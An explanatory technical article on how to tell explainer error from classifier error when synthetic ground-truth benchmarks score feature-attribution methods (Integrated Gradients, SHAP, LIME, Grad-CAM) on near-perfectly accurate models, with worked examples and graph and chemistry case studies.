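# Separating explanation error from classifier error when a model's accuracy is near perfect

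## What is compared when an explanation is checked against a ground truth?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a molecule, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on labelled examples and then test it on held-out examples, which were not used in training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these examples that the classifier labels correctly. For two-class tasks, developers often also report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the decision threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Near-perfect accuracy means about 95% or more, or an AUC close to 1.

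Neither figure shows which parts of the input the classifier relied on. Feature attribution is meant to show this by giving every input feature (a pixel, a word, an atom, a column in a table) a score for how much it contributed to the output. The method that computes the scores is called the explainer. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical use. A cancer detector learns from X-ray images that come from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre has far more cancer cases, and it puts a small timestamp on its images. A classifier could score well by reading the timestamp, and a doctor would want an explanation that exposes this.

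To find out whether an explainer works, researchers test it on data whose rule they know. They might generate pictures of squares and circles, train a classifier to tell them apart, and check whether the explanation highlights the shape. If it highlights something else, the explainer may have misdescribed the classifier, or the classifier may have reached the right labels in another way, which the explainer described correctly.

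### How explainers compute their scores

The plain gradient is the simplest explainer. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel and use its absolute value as the pixel's importance. Near a given image, the class score is roughly linear in the pixels, with these derivatives as weights, so a small change to a pixel with a large derivative changes the score a lot.

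A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which causes trouble where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ as an example. It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the only input variable gets no credit for the whole change in the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ (for images, often a black picture) to the input $x$:

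$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full change. The feature scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The paper also presented Integrated Gradients as the only method of its kind that satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove four other characterisations.

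SHAP borrows from game theory. The Shapley value divides the proceeds of a game among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's output as the proceeds. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Reveal the features one at a time, record how much $v$ moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders of arrival. With $N$ for the set of all features, this gives

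$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical. Kernel SHAP estimates them with a weighted linear regression on a sample of subsets.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also fits a linear model. It makes many altered copies of one input by deleting some of the words or greying out some of the image regions, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits the linear model, with at most $K$ features, to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Its inventors chose these weights by judgement. The model's coefficients are the attribution. LIME therefore describes the classifier's behaviour around one input, and a feature that matters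 there may matter little elsewhere.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of feature maps, each a small grid of detector responses. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map in the last convolutional layer to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. It enlarges the resulting heat map, which is 14 by 14 cells for the common VGG-16 network, to the size of the image. The heat map can show which object mattered but is too coarse to trace the outline of a small one.

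The five explainers measure different things in different units. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME produce positive and negative scores, while Grad-CAM and the plain gradient in the form above produce only non-negative ones. Anyone who compares them must first decide how to treat the signs and how to put the scores on a common scale.

### Data ground truth and model ground truth

The data ground truth, $G$, consists of the features that determine the label in the process that produced the data. The designers of a synthetic benchmark know $G$ because they wrote the labelling rule. For example, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) labels molecules as binding to an imaginary protein if they satisfy a rule such as "carbonyl and no phenyl". Carbonyl and phenyl are small groups of atoms, and $G$ marks the atoms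 in those groups.

The model ground truth, $M$, consists of the features that the trained model's output depends on. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the same distinction between ground truths for the data-generating process and for the model's behaviour. They judge an explainer only against the model's behaviour, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. The explanation, $E$, is the set of scores that the explainer produces.

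*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations* (2023) distinguishes between ground truth extracted from synthetic data and ground truth extracted from interpretable models. Synthetic data supply $G$ but do not establish what a network trained on them does. An interpretable model, such as a linear formula with visible weights, supplies $M$ but is far simpler than the networks that people want explained. Researchers can also obtain a reference explanation by altering one part of the input at a time and recording the change in the output.

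$M$ also needs a definition before anyone can measure it. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two respectable methods disagree about a fully known function. The model outputs the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to the first number, because it is always the smaller along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation gives each number one half, because the output rises only when the second number is added, and each number is added second in half of the orderings. Setting either number to zero reduces the output to 0, so a test that removes one feature at a time finds them equally important. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two attributions somewhat subjective. Any explanation error that a benchmark reports for this function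 therefore rests on a particular definition of "depends on".

SHAP involves a related choice about how to fill in the features outside the set $S$. One option draws their values independently of the known features. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes this as true to the model, and notes that it tests the model on feature combinations that never occur in practice. The other option conditions on the known features, so that the filled-in values respect the correlations in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application, and presents a credit-risk example and a biological one in which different choices perform better. Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not determine which option to use. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that there are several Shapley values, which differ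 in how they use the model and the training data.

Much of this disagreement is about how large a feature's score should be. There is more agreement about features that the model ignores. Zhou and colleagues observe that SHAP and LIME define attribution differently, but that an explanation from either would be undeniably bad if it highlighted such features. This is one reason to use a ground truth that marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant without specifying exact scores.

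### The usual scores

A benchmark summarizes the comparison of $E$ with a ground truth in one number. McCloskey and colleagues introduced the attribution AUC, which applies the ROC calculation to features instead of examples. Atoms that belong to the rule get the label 1, all others get 0, and the attribution scores rank them. In one of their molecules, where the rule requires a phenyl ring, the six ring atoms scored between 0.07 and 0.29 and no other atom scored above 0.03. Every ring atom outranked every other atom, so the attribution AUC was 1. When a rule requires a group to be absent, McCloskey and colleagues reverse the signs of the scores before calculating the AUC. They strictly distinguish the attribution AUC from the model AUC, which measures how well the classifier predicts the labels.

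The attribution share, which Zhou and colleagues write as Attr%, is the fraction of total absolute attribution that falls on a chosen set of features $R$. With $s_i$ for the score of feature $i$ and $D$ features in all,

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

The share of an explanation's scores that falls inside the ground-truth region $R$ depends on the size of $R$. If $R$ covers 40% of an image, an explainer that spreads its scores evenly gets a share of 0.4 without identifying the region, so the share has to be compared with the fraction of the image that $R$ covers.

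Some explainers select features without weighting them, and an evaluator can turn any attribution into a selection by keeping the features with the $k$ highest scores. Let $K$ be the selected set and $T$ the ground-truth set. Precision is the fraction of selected features that are in the ground truth, $|K \cap T| / |K|$. Recall is the fraction of ground-truth features that the explainer selected, $|K \cap T| / |T|$. Intersection over union divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set, $|K \cap T| / |K \cup T|$. If both sets contain ten pixels and share six, precision and recall are both 0.6 and the intersection over union is 6/14, or about 0.43. Recall needs to be read alongside precision because selecting every feature guarantees full recall.

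Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, extend precision and recall to continuous scores. Their soft precision is $\sum_j |a_j g_j| / \sum_j |a_j|$, where $a_j$ is the attribution and $g_j$ the ground truth of feature $j$. When the ground truth is a binary mask, soft precision equals the attribution share. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) lists several other scores that compare the top $n$ features of the explanation with those of the ground truth. Feature agreement counts the features in common, sign agreement also requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same sign and position.

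Which of two explanations ranks higher can depend on the metric. Suppose only the first two of four features are relevant. An explanation with attributions (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) has an attribution AUC of 1 and an attribution share of 0.6. Attributions of (0.8, 0.04, 0.1, 0.06) raise the share to 0.84 but lower the AUC to 0.5, because the second relevant feature now ranks below both irrelevant ones. Two benchmarks with the same data, model and explainers could therefore produce opposite rankings if they used different metrics.

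### Splitting the discrepancy

Now place $G$, $M$ and $E$ on a common scale, as lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, with one number for each feature. The difference between explanation and data ground truth then splits exactly:

$$E - G = (E - M) + (M - G)$$

The left-hand side is the measured discrepancy, $E - M$ is the explanation error, and $M - G$ is the classifier error. Classifier error differs from misclassification, which is a wrong predicted label. A model can have a large classifier error without misclassifying any test input.

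To express the sizes of these differences, let $d$ be a distance. The L1 distance is convenient: it adds up the absolute differences over all features, and for lists that sum to 1 it runs from 0 to 2. Any distance obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct way. Applied to $E$, $M$ and $G$ it gives

$$|\,d(E,M) - d(M,G)\,| \;\le\; d(E,G) \;\le\; d(E,M) + d(M,G)$$

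A benchmark measures only $d(E,G)$, because its designers wrote down $G$ and the explainer produced $E$. They have no direct record of $M$.

An example shows how little this one number determines. Suppose each image has a left and a right patch, and the designers label it positive when the combined brightness of the two patches passes a threshold. The rule weights the patches equally, so $G = (0.5, 0.5)$. Suppose also that in every image of the dataset both patches are bright or both are dark. A classifier that reads only the left patch will then label every image correctly, and its model ground truth is $M = (1, 0)$. A classifier that weights the patches equally will also label every image correctly, but its model ground truth is $M = (0.5, 0.5)$. The table combines these classifiers with different explanations.

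| Case | G | M | E | Classifier error d(M,G) | Explanation error d(E,M) | Measured discrepancy d(E,G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (b) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (c) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In case (a), the discrepancy of 1 comes entirely from the classifier, because it ignores the right patch and the explainer reports this correctly. In case (b), the same discrepancy comes entirely from the explainer. The benchmark's designers see the same $G$ and $E$ in both cases, so they could not distinguish the cases by studying the explanations more closely. For the classifier that reads only the left patch, an explanation of $(0, 1)$ would also give a discrepancy of 1, even though it highlights the wrong patch and has an explanation error of 2, the largest possible.

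Case (c) has no discrepancy, although both errors are 1, because the classifier error $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the explanation error $(-0.5, 0.5)$ cancel. This can happen with a standard explainer. Suppose we apply SHAP to the classifier that reads only the left patch, filling in unknown features according to the correlations in the data. The right patch always matches the left, so knowing either one determines the classifier's output. Whichever patch comes first in the order gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. If we fill in unknown features independently instead, SHAP gives the right patch no credit and the explanation is $(1, 0)$, as in case (a). A benchmark scored against $G$ would rank the correlated version above the independent one, even though only the independent version matches the model.

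A larger test set does not help, because the bounds also hold for averages over many images. A classifier that uses only the left patch does so on every image, so its error does not average out the way random noise would.

If the classifier error $d(M,G)$ is known to be at most 0.1, the explanation error lies within 0.1 of the measured discrepancy, so a discrepancy of 0.6 means an explanation error between 0.5 and 0.7. If $d(M,G)$ is zero, the explanation error equals the discrepancy. These bounds apply to true distances. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a similarity score that sums, over features, the smaller of the two values. The bounds carry over to this score because, for lists that sum to 1, it equals one minus half the L1 distance. They do not carry over to attribution AUC, which compares a ranking with a set. Classifier error can lower attribution AUC just as explanation error can,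 but these bounds cannot be used to determine by how much.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with $M$, regardless of what people expect to see. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to humans. In one of its examples, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will believe the model reasoned in a way it did not, which Jacovi and Goldberg regard as perhaps the worst outcome.

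An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model, so better performance by users is no evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that come with sensible-looking highlights, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

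An explanation can be faithful to the classifier even when it looks implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% held-out accuracy, just short of near-perfect. LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to religion. A reader who judged by plausibility would have rejected the explanation. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so relying on the word would help a classifier fit the training data.

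Many evaluations compare explanations with human expectations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement with human judgement supports only an explanation's plausibility. They cite SmoothGrad, a variant of the gradient method that its inventors presented as an improvement because its maps are less noisy and easier to read, although nobody had shown that a correct map should be smooth. Another common test measures how much attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the surroundings may also contribute to a prediction, and point to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients highlighted the leaf as well.

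Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided gold labels in any test of faithfulness, because such labels carry assumptions about what the model *should* do. A synthetic rule is known and more exact than a human annotation, but it still describes what the model should do. Scoring against $G$ therefore gives credit for the expected answer, and in case (c) it gives full credit to an explanation that is wrong about the model.

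There is no agreed way to measure faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that researchers assess it through proxies with different assumptions, so their conclusions vary across tasks and models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines pairs of measures that conflict even on a single prediction, with each scoring the opposite explanation higher. Designed data are appealing partly because they seem to avoid this problem by providing a known answer in place of a proxy.

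### The inference from accuracy

The known answer is $G$, but a test of the explainer needs $M$. Benchmark designers usually take the classifier's high accuracy as evidence that the two match. Zhang and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that once a model reaches peak performance on the synthetic data, it has learned the association the designers intended.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) takes the same step. Its dataset consists of six kinds of geometric shape (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty) on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background does not predict the class, so the paper treats any attribution to it as an error and considers it reasonable to assume that the model's decision regions match the shapes. This design removes one source of classifier error, since a model gains nothing by using the background,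 but it does less to establish that the model uses the whole shape. Zhang and colleagues use a similar dataset to ask whether the network identifies a square by the entire figure, its straight lines or only its corners, and they show that a model with perfect accuracy can ignore features its designers intended it to use.

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the model from errors in the attribution method, so they built Integrated Gradients on axioms. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which covers networks that process data such as molecules and social networks, calls it incorrect to score an explainer against a ground-truth explanation that the model does not rely on. McCloskey and colleagues found that their models had near-perfect AUCs but often low attribution AUCs, which meant that either the attribution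 technique was weak or the models had failed to learn the rule.

The claim to test is that the model is almost never wrong, so the mismatch comes from the explainer. The first step is that near-perfect accuracy makes $d(M,G)$ close to zero, and the second is that $d(E,G)$ is therefore close to $d(E,M)$. The triangle inequality guarantees the second step. Accuracy does not guarantee the first, because it only counts wrong labels, and classifiers with the same accuracy can depend on different features. The two classifiers in the patch example have the same accuracy but different values of $M$.

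## Does near-perfect accuracy show that a model uses the intended features?

A classifier can reach near-perfect accuracy without the intended features if other features predict the label just as well. Even if it does use the intended features, irrelevant ones may also shift its score without lowering its accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls.

### When several features each predict the label

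Zhang and colleagues apply the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman wrote about in 2001, to attribution. They say that many models of the same class can be equally accurate while using different information.

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal the label (+1 or −1) in every example. Every model of the form $w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, then produces the same output on every example, so all these models have the same accuracy and training loss. Their gradient attributions are $(w, 1-w)$, which can give all the credit to either feature or split it in any proportion. With $k$ features of this kind, each of the $2^k - 1$ non-empty subsets is sufficient for perfect accuracy, so ten features give 1,023 such subsets. All of them fit the data equally well, so which one a network uses depends on its architecture, its random starting weights and the training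 procedure.

The alternative feature does not have to match the label exactly. If it agrees with the label in 98% of examples, a classifier that uses only that feature will have 98% accuracy and will pass a benchmark where 95% counts as proof of learning.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a training set of two images, one per class. The first shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The second shows a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Both objects in each image count as data ground truth. The trained network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network's accuracy was 100% on the edge objects and 50%, the chance level, on the central objects. They conclude that it used only the edge objects.

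With one central object per class, 50% accuracy means that the network gave both objects the same label. The central objects may still have shifted its score without changing the label, so "completely ignored" is slightly stronger than the test supports. The network may not have used the shapes of the edge objects either, since their positions alone distinguish the classes. Two images also can't show how often networks neglect a designed feature in training sets of ordinary size.

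A benchmark could therefore badly underrate a correct explanation. Suppose the central object covers three quarters of the ground-truth pixels and an explainer highlights exactly the edge object. The explainer's precision is 1, but its recall is only 0.25 because it missed a region that did not affect the network's decision. Zhang and colleagues concluded that designing the data is not enough, and set the weights of their test networks by hand.

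### Accuracy depends on the decision, attribution on the score

A two-class network computes a score and predicts the positive class if the score exceeds a threshold. Explainers usually explain the score. Let $x_1$ be the label, +1 or −1, and let $x_2$ be noise, drawn uniformly from the interval $[-1,1]$ independently of the label. Consider the model

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

with a threshold of 0. For a positive example the score is at least $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, and for a negative one it is at most $-0.1$. The accuracy is 100% and the model AUC is 1.

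The gradient is $(1, 0.9)$ everywhere, so 47% of the attribution ($0.9/1.9$) falls on the noise. This is faithful to the model, so the explanation error is zero. Moving $x_2$ across its whole range changes the score by 1.8, and switching $x_1$ changes it by 2. On the common scale, $G = (1, 0)$ and $M = (0.53, 0.47)$, so the classifier error is about 0.95 in L1 distance.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the two features scores of $x_1$ and $0.9x_2$, as does SHAP when it fills in unknown features independently. The noise's share now varies with the input, from 0 when $x_2 = 0$ to 47% when $x_2 = \pm 1$, and averages about 29%. The size of the noise's contribution differs between explainers, but all of them correctly show that the noise contributes.

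When inputs have many features, noise can receive a much larger share of the attribution while the model stays accurate. If we replace the single noise feature with 100 independent ones, each uniform on $[-1,1]$ and weighted 0.1, most of the noise cancels out and the model is still right about 96% of the time. But the noise features have a combined weight of 10, against 1 for the label feature, so they receive 10/11, or 91%, of the gradient attribution. An image has thousands of pixels, and a benchmark that measures attribution share could give a very poor score to an accurate description of such a model.

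Training with the logistic loss, a common objective for two-class networks, discourages models like these because the loss penalises low confidence as well as mistakes, and independent noise raises its average. With enough data, training should push the weights on the noise towards zero, though in a small dataset the noise may correlate with the label by chance and keep some weight. The example therefore shows how far a model can depart from the intended rule and still be accurate, but a real network may be much closer to that rule. Comparing held-out loss could help detect reliance on noise, but it could not distinguish between two features that duplicate each other, since the loss is the same for every $w$.

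### Planted motifs in graph benchmarks

Tests of explainers for graph neural networks include well-documented cases of classifiers that predict the right labels without using the intended features. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and a node's degree is its number of edges. A graph neural network repeatedly updates its representation of each node with information from the node's neighbours. The first explainer made specifically for these networks was GNNExplainer, from 2019, which searches for a small subgraph that most influences a prediction (Chaszczewicz, 2023, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*). Its inventors tested it on random graphs with small planted patterns called motifs. The motifs determine the classes, and a good explainer is supposed to find them. One common motif is the "house", a square of four nodes with a fifth on top forming a triangular roof.

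Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, listed the pitfalls of comparing explanations with a ground truth. Several of them make a good explainer look bad. A network may predict one class from a bias term, a constant it adds to a score whatever the input, so nothing in the graph is evidence for that class. A graph may also contain redundant evidence, such as two motifs where one would be enough. The network's architecture may suit evidence other than the motif, or the network may be too weak to have found the motif. Trivial ground truths can instead make a bad explainer look good, because even a random choice of nodes or edges can recover them. Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, also found common pitfalls in synthetic data generation, evaluation metrics and how explanations are presented.

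*DT+GNN* (2022) illustrates the bias-term pitfall with a graph network built from decision trees so that people can read its rules. On a dataset of houses and cycles (closed rings of nodes), the network learned what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". The explanations were correct for houses but not for cycles. In another dataset, where the motifs are cycles attached to a tree, the network found nodes of degree 2 and then classified each node by whether it had such neighbours. The correct explanation for a node was its neighbours' neighbours, because they determine those degrees. An explainer that highlighted the whole cycle would have matched the dataset's ground truth but misdescribed the network.

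A network may also need only part of a motif. If triangles appear nowhere else in the graphs, detecting the triangular roof is enough to recognise a house. Suppose a network uses only the triangle, and an explainer gives equal positive scores to its three nodes and zero to everything else. Three of the five house nodes outrank the rest of the graph, and the other two tie with it. The attribution AUC is $(3 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5)/5 = 0.8$, even though the explanation correctly identifies the nodes the network uses.

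Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, showed that commonly used datasets can have a second labelling rule that has nothing to do with recognising a motif. They used four synthetic datasets, all built on random graphs:

- BA2Motif: a house or a five-node cycle
- BA2grid: a three-by-three grid or no motif
- GridHouse: a grid and a house together, or only one of them
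- HouseColors: a green house or a blue house

They trained three architectures on each. GIN and GC are convolutional and have a separate trained layer for each round of updates. GESN repeats a single layer whose weights stay at their initial values. The best model of each architecture reached an accuracy of 1 on the training, validation and test data.

In three of the datasets, a graph's average degree is enough to identify its class. In BA2grid, it is at most 1.93 in one class and at least 2.20 in the other. In GridHouse, the corresponding limits are 2.30 and 2.34. In BA2Motif, the average degree is exactly 2 in one class and 2.08 in the other, because a five-node cycle has five edges and a house has six. These values correspond to 25-node graphs with 25 and 26 edges. Each edge adds to the degree of two nodes, so the averages are 50/25 and 52/25. A network can therefore classify every BA2Motif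 graph correctly by detecting the effect of one extra edge.

Fontanesi and colleagues scored the explanations against the planted motifs and then against a new ground truth for the degree rule, the nodes with degree above 3. The table shows the average attribution AUC for Integrated Gradients (IG) and for CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that computes each node's contribution to the output.

| Dataset | Network | IG, motif | IG, degree rule | CAM, motif | CAM, degree rule |
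|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.808 | 1.0 | 0.806 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.863 | 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| BA2grid | GC | 0.904 | 0.952 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| BA2Motif | GESN | 0.776 | 1.0 | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| BA2Motif | GIN | 1.0 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| BA2Motif | GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.777 | 0.987 | 0.696 | 1.0 |
| GridHouse | GIN | 0.834 | 1.0 | 0.903 | 0.847 |
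| GridHouse | GC | 0.823 | 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.9 |

For GESN, both explainers score between 0.70 and 0.81 against the motifs and at least 0.987 against the degree rule. An evaluator who knew only about the motifs would have seen mediocre explanations of a network with perfect accuracy and would probably have blamed the explainers. HouseColors serves as a control because its two classes have the same range of average degrees, so the shortcut is not available. On that dataset, IG and CAM score at least 0.947 against the houses for all three architectures.

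The results for the other two architectures are less clear. For GIN on BA2grid, IG agrees better with the degree rule and CAM with the motif, although both explain the same network. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute IG's higher scores to its use of gradients, which may favour well-connected nodes when the node features carry no information. They conclude that GIN and GC follow the motifs, but GC on BA2Motif does not fit this conclusion well, since both explainers agree better with the degree rule there. Inferring a network's rule from explanations is also circular, because it assumes that the explanations are faithful. Counting edges shows that the second rule exists without relying on any explainer.

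Against the motifs, GNNExplainer mostly scored closer to random explanations than to IG or CAM, and Fontanesi and colleagues dropped it as unreliable. They reported no scores for it under the degree rule. For GESN on these three datasets, they therefore judged GNNExplainer against a ground truth that the network apparently did not use.

If the designers of a dataset know of several valid rationales, they can score an explanation against each one. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* calculates the intersection over union between the explanation and each valid ground truth and keeps the highest value. In a dataset of mutagenic molecules (those that damage DNA), it accepts carbon rings with either of two chemical groups, NH₂ or NO₂. An explainer can then get a full score for highlighting whichever group the network used, but it can also get one for highlighting NH₂ when the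 network relied on NO₂. The method also requires a complete list of the alternatives, and the designers of the motif datasets had not listed average degree.

An explainer can also get undeserved credit when the network doesn't rely on the features that the dataset treats as ground truth. Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, built a dataset in which they could make the type of base graph correlate with the motif. They trained one network on a version without the correlation and another on a biased version with it. The explainer PGExplainer gave similar explanations for both networks and highlighted the motif even in the biased one, so it would have scored well against the motif. Zhao and colleagues count this as a failure to expose the bias, though they acknowledge that the true explanation is unknown for the biased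 network, which may still have used the motif to some extent.

Newer benchmarks differ in what they use as ground truth. B-XAIC (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) provides real molecules with known rationales for their labels, but a trained network may not rely on those rationales. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini et al., 2025) instead uses the model itself as the ground truth.

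### Scoring only the correct predictions

Some evaluators try to keep the classifier's mistakes out of the comparison by scoring explanations only for inputs that it classified correctly. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) does this in its benchmark, where a network answers questions about rendered images of geometric objects. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the ground truth is the set of pixels that show the sphere. If the network relied on a different object and answered incorrectly, a heat map that faithfully explained its answer would highlight the wrong object and get a low score. Dropping wrong answers removes such cases.

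At near-perfect accuracy there are few of them to remove. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $m_c$ the average explanation score on correct predictions and $m_w$ the average on wrong ones. The average over all inputs is $a\,m_c + (1-a)\,m_w$, so the filter changes the result by

$$m_c - \bigl[a\,m_c + (1-a)\,m_w\bigr] = (1-a)(m_c - m_w)$$

For scores between 0 and 1, removing misclassified graphs changes the average score by at most $1-a$, where $a$ is the accuracy. At 98% accuracy, the change is at most 0.02. In the experiments by Fontanesi and colleagues, the accuracy was 1, so filtering would not have removed any graphs, and the low scores for GESN would not have changed.

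The filter does not remove all guesses. Objects in CLEVR-XAI have one of two materials, so a network that guesses on questions about material will be right about half the time. If it recognizes the material in 90% of these questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy will be about 95%, and about one in nineteen of its correct answers will be a guess. The filter also keeps correct answers that the network derived from evidence outside the ground truth.

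Arras and colleagues also design the images to limit classifier error. Every image has the same plain background, which carries no information about the answer. Objects often stand close together or overlap, which makes it harder for a network to recognise them by the empty space around them. The scoring rules require only that most of the attribution fall on the target, since a classifier may rely on just part of an object. These measures work best for questions about a single object. For questions that involve counting or comparing, Arras and colleagues say there is no unique way to define the relevant objects, and provide three ground truths of increasing size. A correct answer does not show which of them, if any, describes what the network used.

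In *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features*, Walter, Webb and Gillet (2024) labelled 7,336 chemical compounds with Derek Nexus, an expert system containing structural alerts (patterns of atoms associated with mutagenicity). A compound counted as toxic if it matched an alert, and the matching atoms were the ground truth. They calculated attribution AUCs only for true positives, the toxic compounds that the network recognised. They excluded false negatives, the toxic compounds that it predicted to be harmless, because an explanation of such a prediction cannot be expected to show the cause of toxicity. They regard a missed compound as the network's mistake, and they wanted to evaluate the explainer.

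The network with one hidden layer had a validation accuracy of 0.903, which is not near-perfect, and a model AUC of 0.970. The filter removed the toxic compounds that the network missed, about 7% of those in the validation set. Integrated Gradients had a median attribution AUC of 0.964 on the remaining compounds, but about 18% of them scored below 0.8. The filter cannot show whether the network or the explainer caused these low scores.

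Two of the alerts almost always appeared together with a third, the alert for alkylating agents, so a network could learn only one of the patterns and still correctly classify compounds that contained both. When a compound matched several alerts, the ground truth included the atoms of all of them, even though one alert was enough to make the label toxic. If the network used only one of the patterns, a faithful explainer would therefore get a lower attribution AUC. These compounds would still pass the filter because they are true positives.

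Walter and colleagues also trained a network on laboratory results for mutagenicity but kept the alerts as the ground truth for its explanations. Integrated Gradients had a median attribution AUC of 0.905, lower than for the network trained on the alerts, although they again scored only true positives. They had expected a decline because the network had not learned from the alerts they used to judge its explanations.

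## When a near-perfect model gets poor attributions, how can one find out which is at fault?

If an explanation highlights features that the labelling rule doesn't use, a researcher can change those features, keep the rule satisfied, and see whether the model's prediction changes. McCloskey and colleagues did this with their molecule-binding networks. Their 2018 preprint contains the main experiment, and the journal version, *Using Attribution to Decode Binding Mechanism in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2019), adds a much larger test on edited molecules.

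Chemists would like to use such networks to identify the atoms that make a molecule bind to a protein, which would help them improve drug candidates. Nobody knows these atoms for certain in any large set of real molecules, so McCloskey and colleagues invented their own binding rules.

### Sixteen invented binding rules

One study took molecules from ZINC12, a database of drug-like compounds, and labelled them with 16 rules. Each rule used up to four fragments from a list of ten, joined by "and", "or" and "no". The labels followed the rules exactly, so experimental error could not explain any mistakes.

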